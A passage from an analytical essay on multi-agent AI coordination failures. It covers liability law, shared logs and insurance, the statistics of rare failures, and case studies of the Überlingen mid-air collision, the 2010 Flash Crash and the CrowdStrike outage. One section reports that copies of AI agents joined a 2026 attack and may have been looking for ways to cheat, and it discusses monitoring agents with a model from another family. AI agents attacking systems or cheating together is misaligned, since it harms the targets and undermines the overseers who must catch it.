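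A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew its 2022 proposal in the second half of 2025. Fault claims therefore depend on national law, and Micallef Grimaud, a lawyer writing from Malta, expects them to need complex analysis case by case (*The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). National governments have also been slow to write the Product Liability Directive into their own law. Only Hungary had done so by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and Ireland had not published a draft as of 4 December.

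In the United States, liability is mostly governed by state law. Juries commonly assign each party at fault a percentage of the blame, but states differ on what the victim can collect. Suppose a jury puts 70% of a $100,000 loss on the carrier and 30% on the warehouse, and the carrier is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect all $100,000 from the warehouse, which can try to recover $70,000 from the carrier. Under several liability, the clinic gets $30,000.

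*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, found that some of the blame shifted from AI systems to the people using them. It recommends joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause a harm that can't be divided. It notes that Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability for negligence but already make an exception for some environmental harms. The researchers acknowledge that their proposal might slow deployment.

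Joint and several liability protects the victim but does little to improve the incentive in the vaccine example. If both companies are solvent and each can recover the other's share from it, each still pays 50.

American courts have also dealt with victims who can't tell which of two careless parties hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a third, and one pellet hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. The same reasoning would suit a joint failure where only the companies hold the evidence. But both hunters had been careless, which may not be true of two companies whose agents each acted reasonably.

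### Identifiers, shared logs, insurance and incident reports

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, held a workshop with the Brookings Institution and set out practical steps from it in *New Memo* (September 2026). The memo recommends standard agent identifiers and registries, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring, and ways to report incidents before they spread. It also recommends using liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward care. The Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) describes a follow-up seminar on which organisations should take each of these steps.

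An identifier would tell the warehouse whose agent it was dealing with. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025), an earlier article by two Foundation employees, compared identifiers to the transponders that let others track a ship's position, route and owner. But an identifier doesn't show what went wrong. Developers also have a reason to resist identifiers if platforms block the agents that identify themselves, as Amazon does with some.

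Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find an agent's owner without registering every agent. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive code, such as an unusual reference number in a support message, where the agent will read it. The company that hosts the agent's language model then searches a short stretch of its logs for the code to find the customer's account. This works only if the agent runs on a hosted model and still reads what the investigator plants, so it may be too late once an incident has ended.

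Shared logs would help more with finding the cause. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a system for agents from different organisations in which the receiving company keeps a signed log of each action it allows. Every entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering would show. The log also stores a fingerprint of each request's details instead of the details themselves, which protects business secrets while letting an investigator check a disclosed message against the record. But the receiving company logs nothing when it refuses a request, and in a joint failure the refusal may be the crucial event, for example if the warehouse had turned down a request for a cold room and the carrier's agent had missed the reply.

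*AUDITA* adds 393 bytes to each message, or less than 400 extra megabytes per million messages, so storage is cheap. Secrecy is a harder problem. An agent's instructions may include the highest price its owner will pay or the customers it favours, and no company wants a rival to read them. But software found the decisive step much less often without the agents' instructions and inputs, so a log that leaves out every secret may also lack the information needed to find the cause. An independent investigator who could see both companies' records in confidence would reduce this conflict, but somebody would have to pay for the investigator.

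Companies also need an agreement before they can keep shared logs. The Australian AI Safety Institute distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace can make logging a condition of entry, but nobody can require it of every agent on the open web.

In the vaccine example, an insurer that covered both the carrier and the warehouse would bear the whole loss of 100, so it would save money by requiring one of them to spend 60 on checks. If the two companies had different insurers, each insurer would bear only 50, and neither would save money by requiring the checks. Insurers also need records of past losses to set their prices, and companies have little reason to publish failures that could lead to lawsuits.

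Compulsory incident reports could supply those records, and a regulator with many reports might notice that the same two agents kept failing in different companies' warehouses. Deciding what companies must report is hard. If they had to report every botched order, the important cases would be difficult to pick out, but a rule limited to serious harm would miss minor mix-ups that could have given a warning. Companies will also report more honestly if a report can't be used against them in court, but that protection would take evidence away from the clinic.

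## Can experience reveal failures that happen only in rare crises?

Courts, logs and incident reports all start from a failure that has already happened. Premise 4 of the sceptical case is that failures between agents are frequent and mild enough for developers to learn from them before a disaster. Waymo, for example, could learn how its cars behave around school buses on any school day. But some faults appear only in a shortage, a blackout or a market panic, and developers may not discover them until they cause a disaster.

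### What learning from failure saves

Suppose a fault causes failures at random, *r* times a year on average, and developers remove it *d* years after the first failure. The chance of at least one failure in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*rT*). If one occurs, up to *rd* more follow on average before developers remove the fault. The expected number of failures is therefore at most (1 − e^(−*rT*))(1 + *rd*), compared with *rT* if nobody corrected the fault.

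The table covers ten years and assumes that a correction takes a tenth of a year, or about five weeks:

| Strikes per year | Failures if nobody corrects the fault | Failures if developers correct it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 11 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 9% |

Developers who learn from failure need about one failure to find each fault. That is well worth it if the fault would otherwise botch an order twice a week. If the fault causes a failure once in 50 years, they will probably see none in the first ten, and if they do see one, the harm has already happened. Correcting faults faster wouldn't help, because even instant correction leaves the last row at 0.18.

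If there were 500 such rare faults, each causing a disaster when it strikes, they would cause about 100 disasters in ten years without corrections and about 91 with them. Even with corrections, about 409 of the faults would remain after ten years.

The formula can overstate how quickly developers fix a fault, because it assumes that they recognise it the first time and that their first correction works. But it also leaves out warnings short of a real failure that could help them fix the fault sooner.

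### Testing instead of waiting

Developers can also look for rare failures before release. If two agents fail in a share *p* of their encounters, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Developers therefore need about 3/*p* failure-free encounters to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below *p*. For a rate of one in a million, that means 3 million encounters.

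The figure of about 3 million encounters is for only one pair of agents. If ten developers each have five versions of their agent in use, each of the 50 versions can meet 45 from other companies. Those 1,125 pairings need about 3.4 billion encounters. Every new version adds 45 pairings, which require another 135 million encounters.

A random sample from the whole market would need only 3 million encounters, but its average could hide a bad pairing. If one pairing fails once in every 1,000 encounters and the others never fail, the average failure rate is about 0.9 in a million. The market would meet the standard even though the two companies in that pairing had a serious problem.

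*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies this kind of calculation to driverless cars. It concludes that the cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. The report's benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report. By the 3/*p* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower than that. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec.

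Kalra and Paddock expected existing fleets to need decades or even centuries to drive enough miles to demonstrate their safety. Waymo's later growth has shortened that time, since a fleet driving 2 million miles a week covers 275 million in under three years. But Waymo drove most of those miles while carrying passengers, so the evidence came after release, when a failure could already hurt someone.

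AI agents can practise much faster than cars can drive. If each encounter takes a minute and 10,000 run at once, the 3.4 billion encounters take about eight months, and each new version takes another nine days. That is expensive but possible, though the result is useful only if the practice encounters resemble the real ones.

### What calm years leave out

Suppose hospitals' purchasing agents and suppliers' agents complete 3 million orders without a failure while suppliers have enough stock. This shows that they rarely fail under those conditions. In a severe shortage they might fail one time in ten or one time in ten million, and the 3 million orders are equally consistent with both rates. If severe shortages come once every 20 years on average, a five-year record has about a 78% chance of containing none.

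Agents behave differently in a crisis partly because unusual messages become common. A supplier's agent that replies "partially confirmed" once in 10,000 orders in normal times may send that reply to nearly every buyer in a shortage. Crises also strain many agents at once, as San Francisco's power cut did to Waymo's cars.

When a crisis does occur, developers learn about only one event, however many failures it causes. If 5,000 orders go wrong on the first day of a shortage, they all share one cause. The next crisis may be a closed port or a cyberattack, which disrupts orders in other ways.

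Small crises can reveal some of the failures that would occur in large ones. Hospitals often run short of a single drug, for example, and a small shortage could expose the same misunderstanding between AI agents as a large one. This is most useful when harm grows in step with the size of the crisis. Small crises reveal much less when a system copes up to some limit and then fails, because they stay below that limit and the system appears to work.

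### Two aircraft above Lake Constance

Airliners carry a device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), that solves the problem of the two cars on a narrow road. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio. At cruising height, it warns the pilots when another aircraft is about 48 seconds away, and at about 35 seconds it orders them to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft exchange messages so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend.

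On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane carrying two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working alone while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years, according to the official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). He was also working at two screens because a delayed Airbus was landing nearby. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and the main phone system. A German controller who saw the danger tried to call him three times and couldn't get through, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

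| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is at the other screen and doesn't hear |
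| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Each crew was following its training. The Boeing's operator taught pilots to obey TCAS even against a controller. The Tupolev's manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool for avoiding collisions and TCAS an additional one, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The international rules didn't resolve the conflict either, because they let pilots use their "best judgement".

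Nobody gained from this failure, and both crews wanted to avoid a collision. If both had obeyed TCAS, the planes would have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if both crews had put the controller's orders first, because he had given the Boeing none, so it would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed more than 1,000 feet below. As with the two AI drivers that had learned American and Indian rules, either convention would have worked if everyone had shared it. The Tupolev's pilots had never received a real TCAS order before, so their own experience couldn't have shown them the problem.

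TCAS also had an interaction fault. Version 7, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its instructions if a pilot did the opposite. But according to the BFU, it could do this only when the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height. Designers had added this condition to prevent frequent reversals, which would have reduced pilots' trust in the system. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same speed, less than 100 feet apart in height, so TCAS never reversed its instructions.

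### A warning from Japan and a slow correction

Something very similar had happened 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when a controller in Tokyo confused two Japan Air Lines flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then told the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend, but the 747's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The pilots could see each other's aircraft, and the 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment. Nine people on the 747 were seriously injured.

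Japanese investigators spent months preparing recommendations that pilots should always follow TCAS. According to the FAA, they issued the recommendations a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

Engineers had known about the software's weakness even earlier. Simulations predicted it in early 2000, according to Chabert and Drévillon's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008), a study for the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists it as a contributing factor in both the Japanese incident and the Überlingen collision.

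| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2000 | Simulations predict the fault |
| January 2001 | Near miss over Japan |
| July 2002 | Collision at Überlingen; EUROCONTROL urges pilots to follow TCAS |
| March 2003 | The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts a clearer rule |
| November 2003 | The new rule takes effect |
| 2004 | European engineers propose the software correction |
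| June 2008 | Standards bodies publish version 7.1, which includes it |
| March 2012 | Proposed European deadline for new aircraft |
| December 2015 | Proposed European deadline for existing aircraft |

The new rule took effect almost three years after the near miss in Japan and about 17 months after the collision. The software update took far longer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and an FAA research centre tested the 2004 proposal (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). AeroSafety World (2009) reports that in December 2008, after the standard was finished, an American representative still thought it premature to discuss a timeline. European specialists had wanted all existing aircraft to have the update by March 2013, but FlightGlobal reports that regulators later proposed December 2015, nearly 16 years after the first prediction. Version 7.1 is now mandatory in European airspace.

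A developer can update its AI agents overnight, which would remove most of the seven years between the new standard and the deadline for old aircraft. It would save less of the previous eight years, which engineers from several countries spent gathering evidence and agreeing on one design. Developers of AI agents would also have to agree on a design if the correction worked only when both sides adopted it.

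Some fixes to TCAS also had to be revised. An older version told pilots "reduce climb", and some heard "climb" and went the wrong way. Version 7 changed the wording to "adjust vertical speed, adjust", but pilots still sometimes went the wrong way, so version 7.1 says "level off". Orders to limit vertical speed made up two thirds of all TCAS orders observed in Europe, so frequent use alone didn't quickly produce clear wording.

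The new rule also did not end the confusion over whether to obey TCAS or the controller. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally after one crew followed first TCAS and then the controller. This account comes from an Aviation Herald report that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

### How much near misses can teach

The sceptic can reply that a rare disaster may have many harmless predecessors. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar report in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* that one large European airline had two cases of the TCAS fault in 14 months. Extrapolated to all European flights, that is about 59 cases a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to about 210 because the estimate rests on only two cases. They estimated that about one case in 217 would end in a collision, or one collision every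 four years.

At 59 cases a year, an uncorrected fault would produce about 590 cases and 2.7 collisions over ten years. If engineers recognised the first case and corrected the fault in five weeks, the formula would give about 7 cases and 0.03 collisions. Near misses can therefore make premise 4 true even for a fault whose disasters are years apart. But a correction that took eight years would lose most of this benefit, leaving about 473 cases and 2.2 collisions.

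People also have to notice the near misses. Monitoring in Europe found only eight other cases in five years, while a rate of 59 a year would have produced almost 300. The airline may have been unlucky, or most cases may have gone unnoticed. Chabert and Drévillon note that these eight were found only because people were looking for them, and that only chance prevented a collision in each. Zeitlin and colleagues add that cases turned up wherever a monitoring programme was running.

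Aviation is unusually good at learning from near misses. Radar and flight recorders show how close two aircraft came, and engineers define a near collision as two aircraft passing less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They estimate that about one in ten near collisions could have been a real collision. There is no similar measure for AI agents. If two agents almost order the same goods twice, but the second order fails because a message happens to arrive late, both companies' records show a normal sale.

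For near misses to reveal a fault, the fault must also produce them in ordinary conditions. The TCAS fault could appear whenever a pilot followed a late instruction from a controller, and whether the aircraft then collided was mostly luck. A fault that appears only during a national shortage produces no near misses in ordinary times. Near misses are therefore much better at revealing disasters that are rare because they need bad luck than disasters that are rare because they need unusual circumstances.

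### Simulations and stress tests

Simulation seems better suited than experience to revealing rare failures, because it revealed the TCAS fault before the fault is known to have affected any aircraft. Engineers can also simulate unusual conditions as often as they like. Zeitlin and colleagues describe runs of about a million simulated encounters based on real traffic patterns, and a special set of 250,000 built around the conditions that trigger the fault.

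The same approach would reduce the number of runs needed to test AI agents. Suppose testers simulate a shortage to show that each pairing fails in fewer than 1% of encounters during one. The 3/*p* rule requires 300 failure-free runs per pairing, or 337,500 for all 1,125 pairings. Testing 100 different kinds of crisis would take about 34 million runs, a hundredth of the 3.4 billion needed for ordinary encounters.

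The results depend on how well the testers predict behaviour. In one model of European traffic, TCAS reduced near collisions to 2% of their normal level if both pilots obeyed it, but only to about 23% if one ignored it. The software correction lowered the 23% to about 20%. In the set of cases built around the fault, it prevented 46% of near collisions, but only about 10% when pilots reacted slowly. The old software would have been very slightly safer if pilots had obeyed more than about 99% of orders, but real pilots obeyed far less often. In records from the Boston area, which began in 1994, most pilots didn't respond promptly and correctly, and a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction.

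Testers of AI agents have an advantage because they can run the actual agents instead of guessing how a pilot would react. They would need access to rivals' agents, with the same instructions and tools those agents have in real use. Agents may also behave differently with different partners, so a simulated market would need a realistic mix of agents.

Simulation can make up for a lack of crises in the record, but testers must also think of a crisis before they can simulate it. The designers of TCAS had considered pilots who disobeyed, so version 7 could reverse its orders. But they hadn't dealt with two aircraft descending side by side. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) says that the reversal logic rested on assumptions and engineering judgement that engineers had to re-examine after experience with the system.

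Public bodies did much of the work that found and measured the fault. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, commissioned the European studies, and the FAA helped to direct the evaluation. Aircraft makers and airlines had a very strong interest in avoiding collisions, and some airlines supplied valuable data. But because so much of the work was public, the case is better evidence for using simulation than for leaving it to the market.

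### Agents that can reason about something new

TCAS follows fixed rules, while an agent built on a language model can think about a situation nobody prepared it for and ask its partner about an unfamiliar message. This is the sceptic's most promising reply, because it doesn't require anyone to have imagined the crisis. These abilities should prevent many failures where the agents have time to talk.

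The agents must first notice that something needs clearing up, which the two copies of Grok 3 in the maze failed to do. Newer models may do better, but the teamwork experiments all took place in calm conditions.

The Überlingen collision also shows that good reasoning can't always make up for missing information. Experienced people in the Tupolev's cockpit recognised that their orders were contradictory, and they had 36 seconds to choose. The BFU considers it understandable that the pilot in command thought his choice was right. An air traffic controller was urgently telling him to descend because of traffic, and he may not have known that when TCAS told him to climb, it would normally be telling the other aircraft to descend. A cleverer pilot with the same information might have made the same choice. Two agents that each reason well from half of the facts can also make sensible but incompatible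 decisions.

Freedom to reason can even make coordination harder. The BFU criticised the international rules for leaving the decision to pilots' judgement, because a pilot has no better basis for deciding than TCAS does. It concluded that pilots should be required to follow a TCAS order at once. A capable AI agent might well see the value of such a rule and follow it in an emergency, but it can't invent the rule alone during the emergency, because the other agents have to know it beforehand.

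## What if failures are fast, or happen everywhere at once?

Premise 5 of the sceptical case is that corrections arrive before the harm spreads. But a developer who fully understands a fault can still correct it too late, especially when agents act faster than people can follow or when thousands of copies of one agent fail on the same day.

Suppose two companies' agents get stuck in a loop that botches 50 orders a minute. The staff need 10 minutes to notice, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to switch the agents off, so the loop botches 1,500 orders. Reacting ten minutes sooner would prevent a third of the harm. Some failures spread. If the loop starts with one pair of agents and the number of affected pairs doubles every two minutes, the loop affects 32,768 pairs after 30 minutes but only 1,024 after 20, so reacting ten minutes sooner would prevent 97% of the harm.

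The repair can wait, because a stopped loop does no further damage. For fast failures, premise 5 therefore depends mostly on how quickly a person or program can stop the agents.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

Stock markets have faced this problem for years, since trading programs from many firms react to one another within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and soon recovered. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs this Flash Crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes it at length. The crash is an unusually well-documented case of several firms' programs together causing harm that probably none would have caused alone, though it wasn't miscoordination in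 the strict sense, because traders have competing goals.

The trouble began with the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Markets were already falling that day, and offers to buy the contract had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
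| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, sell about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the contract for five seconds |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling, with prices already rising |
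| About 3:00 | Most share prices have recovered |

Each minute, the fund's program sold 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, at any price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 contracts trade in one minute. The program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. The same fund had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, but spread it over five hours and did part of it by hand.

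By 2:45 only $58 million in offers to buy remained. Trading then paused, and after it resumed the contract rose more than 40 points in three minutes, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for CME, the company that runs the exchange. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company had a reason to praise its own safeguard, but the regulators also concluded that a pause can work this way.

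The pause existed before the crash. It starts when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price outside a set range, and it had gone off several times in the financial crisis of autumn 2008, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Nobody had to predict the mutual fund's sale, because a halt needs only a warning sign that many different crises share. It works best when the trouble is temporary. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought five seconds might be too short if serious news were driving prices down.

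Individual shares did worse than the E-Mini. Many firms' programs shut themselves down when prices moved too far, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were data errors or the first sign of a catastrophe. Each shutdown was sensible, and one alone would have made little difference, but so many firms left at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades but let many other bad ones stand.

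Halts also need coordination. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some shares that afternoon while other exchanges carried on. Some people told the regulators' staff that the slowdown made prices fall further, because orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers. Others thought it attracted buyers and reduced the fall.

### The safeguards in the next crisis

The first limits on individual shares took effect on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for the next five. In 2013 a more elaborate system called Limit Up/Limit Down replaced them. It sets a band around each security's average price over the last five minutes and blocks trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes.

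On 24 August 2015, after share prices fell steeply abroad, sell orders flooded the American markets as they opened at 9:30. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the NYSE, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) count 1,278 trading pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. More than 1,000 of them affected exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share.

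Traders normally price such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. With trading in many of those shares paused or not yet open, traders couldn't easily tell what the fund was worth, or protect themselves by selling the shares while buying the fund. Many stopped bidding, so the fund's price fell further and triggered a pause in its trading too.

The bands also slowed the recovery because they were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes as afterwards. A heavily traded fund could fall from $100 to $90 in one move before 9:45, but after that it could rise only about 5% at a time, so it might hit limits at $94.50 and about $99.20 on its way back up. Over 60% of the day's pauses came when prices hit the upper limit, and 88% of those came after the bands had narrowed.

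Another safeguard, a 15-minute halt to all American share trading if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, was never triggered. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) examines why, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its main findings. The largest fund that tracks the index fell by 7.8%, but the index fell by only 5.2%. The official calculation still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the NYSE. Wilson and colleagues add that traders held back partly because they feared a market-wide halt.

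Feedback from 2010 did help. The exchanges cancelled very few trades in 2015, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses at all, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. But until that morning the new limits had mostly dealt with one share at a time, so five years of good results were little evidence of how they would work when everything fell together. The industry already knew about one of the defects and was discussing a change to how the bands are set at the opening, which could have prevented 80–90% of the spurious pauses.

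An exchange can pause all trading in its market because every trade goes through it. Agents that deal with one another through websites have no such central point, but each company can limit its own agent without anyone else's agreement, for example by having it stop and ask a person before it spends three times the usual daily amount. Such a limit works well against a loop between two agents but poorly in a national shortage, when every hospital's agent might reach its limit on the same morning, much as many of Waymo's cars stopped at once when San Francisco lost power.

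### A thousand agents and one cause

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a purchasing agent that fails on any given day with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent fails each day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If instead all the failures have one common cause, such as a date format that every agent misreads, then no agent fails on 99.9% of days and every agent fails on the other 0.1%.

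| | Independent failures | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average wait for the first failure | under 2 days | 1,000 days |
| Chance of a year with no failure | practically 0 | 69% |
| Failures on the worst of 1,000 days | usually 5 or 6 | 1,000, or none if the cause never strikes |

The average number of failures is the same, but developers learn at very different rates. When failures are independent, developers can learn from one on most days, and each disrupts only one or a few hospitals for a morning. When failures have a common cause, developers probably see none to learn from in the first year, and the first one hits all 1,000 hospitals at once. It may also do more than 1,000 times the harm of a single hospital's failure, because a hospital whose order goes missing can't borrow supplies from a neighbour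 whose order is missing too.

Real agents probably have both kinds of fault. Suppose nine tenths of the risk is independent and one tenth comes from a common cause. At least one agent then fails on about 59% of days, close to the 63% for purely independent failures, but about once every 27 years all the agents fail together. If the developers correct every fault they see, the independent failures disappear and customers see an almost perfect record, even though the common cause remains.

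### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Hammond and colleagues warn that buying agents from several suppliers may not make failures more independent, because so many agents run on the same few underlying models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

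Models from the same company made more similar errors, but in the smaller set, sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models made the most similar errors even when they came from different companies. Better models could therefore coordinate better, as premise 2 predicts, but also fail together more often.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both miss a question, not how often both miss it. Some questions also have one especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the official answer key. Very accurate models probably miss mainly these questions, which would make their mistakes look alike for reasons that have little to do with a common defect. Multiple-choice tests also don't involve coordinating with a partner.

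Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which is closer to the problem of agents in a market. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. If all 20 used one model and got identical rankings, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from a pool of 20 made by five companies, about 20% got none. Mixing models removed most of the overlap but left far more than independent choices would have. Some of the remaining overlap may reflect good judgement, since some applicants really were unsuitable.

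### An update that crashed 8 million computers

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on other companies' computers, sent out an update that made Windows crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million machines had by then begun repeatedly crashing and restarting, which is an average of over 100,000 machines a minute.

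CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes to a mismatch between two parts of its program. One part expected 21 inputs for a certain kind of check, and the other supplied only 20. The tests, and four updates that CrowdStrike released in March and April, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. An update on 19 July required a specific value. The program then tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed.

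Two agents could have a similar fault that stays hidden because a certain message has never come up between them. Unlike two separate agent developers, CrowdStrike owned both parts and could compare them without anyone else's cooperation, but its engineers still missed the mismatch for almost five months.

One patch can repair every copy of an AI agent within the hour, but the same channel can spread a mistake just as fast. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file also didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of its software was back online by 24 July and about 99%, roughly the normal level, by 29 July. AI agents that run on their developer's servers should be quicker to restart, but a patch still can't undo what they have already done, such as sending lorries to the wrong place.

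### Releasing updates in stages

The usual defence is staged rollout, in which a company sends an update to a small group of users first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program this way, starting with its own computers, but not its frequent smaller updates, which it treated as data rather than software. After the outage it began to stage those too and gave customers more control over when they receive them. A first stage of 1% of the machines would have crashed about 80,000 computers instead of 8 million, and the company would have known within minutes.

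This works for a fault that appears immediately. It would probably not have caught the original mismatch, which was harmless until an update required the 21st item. In the example of the 1,000 hospitals, a one-day trial would miss the common cause 99.9% of the time, whether it ran at ten of them or all 1,000. A longer trial would help, but customers would also wait longer for corrections.

Staged rollout is also worse at catching faults in how two updated agents interact. If 1% of the agents in a market have an update and agents meet at random, only one encounter in 10,000 is between two updated agents. A million encounters a day would still include about 100 of these, enough to reveal a frequent clash but not one that occurs once in 10,000 such encounters. If two developers release updates in the same week, each needs to know about the other's, because neither can test against a version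 it hasn't seen.

### Copies that follow one another

Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. Many copies of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which showed how alike copies can behave. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that when one copy starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others are likely to follow, either because they imitate it or because they all react the same way to something they encounter. He adds that it is unclear how strong the effect of imitation is, because the agents that joined may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

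Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family, and Kim and colleagues' results support this. When they used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it made some of the same mistakes and marked them as correct. But it also overrated weaker models from other companies, so a monitor from another supplier may only partly solve the problem.

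### What variety costs

Similar agents work together more easily, as copies of one model did in the maze experiments. A market that relied on one model would therefore have fewer everyday mix-ups than a mixed market, but it would be more exposed to a single fault.

Using several models instead of one can increase average losses, even if agents on different models coordinate perfectly. Suppose each model has a fault that occurs on 0.1% of days and spoils every encounter involving that model. If all agents run on one model, the fault spoils 100% of encounters on those days. If five models each have a fifth of the market, a fault in one spoils every encounter where either agent uses it, which is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. But with five models that can fail, bad days come about five times as often. The market therefore loses about 80% more encounters on average (5 × 36% = 180% of the single-model loss),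 although a day when one model fails is only about a third as bad.

Whether one model or five is better depends on how harm grows. If each spoiled encounter does the same harm, the single model does less damage in total. If harm rises with the square of the share of encounters that fail, because neighbours can no longer help one another, the five models do about 35% less damage (5 × 0.36² = 0.65). Five models also give developers five times as many chances to see a common-cause failure, and each failure is smaller. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that real models share some faults, which would reduce these benefits.

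No single hospital decides how varied the market is. A hospital that picks a less popular model helps its neighbours slightly by making a shared failure smaller, and its own agent keeps working when the popular model fails. But it bears all of its agent's extra mix-ups on ordinary days, and a working agent helps it less if most of its suppliers are running the model that failed.

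## Should research on coordination rank below research on conflict?

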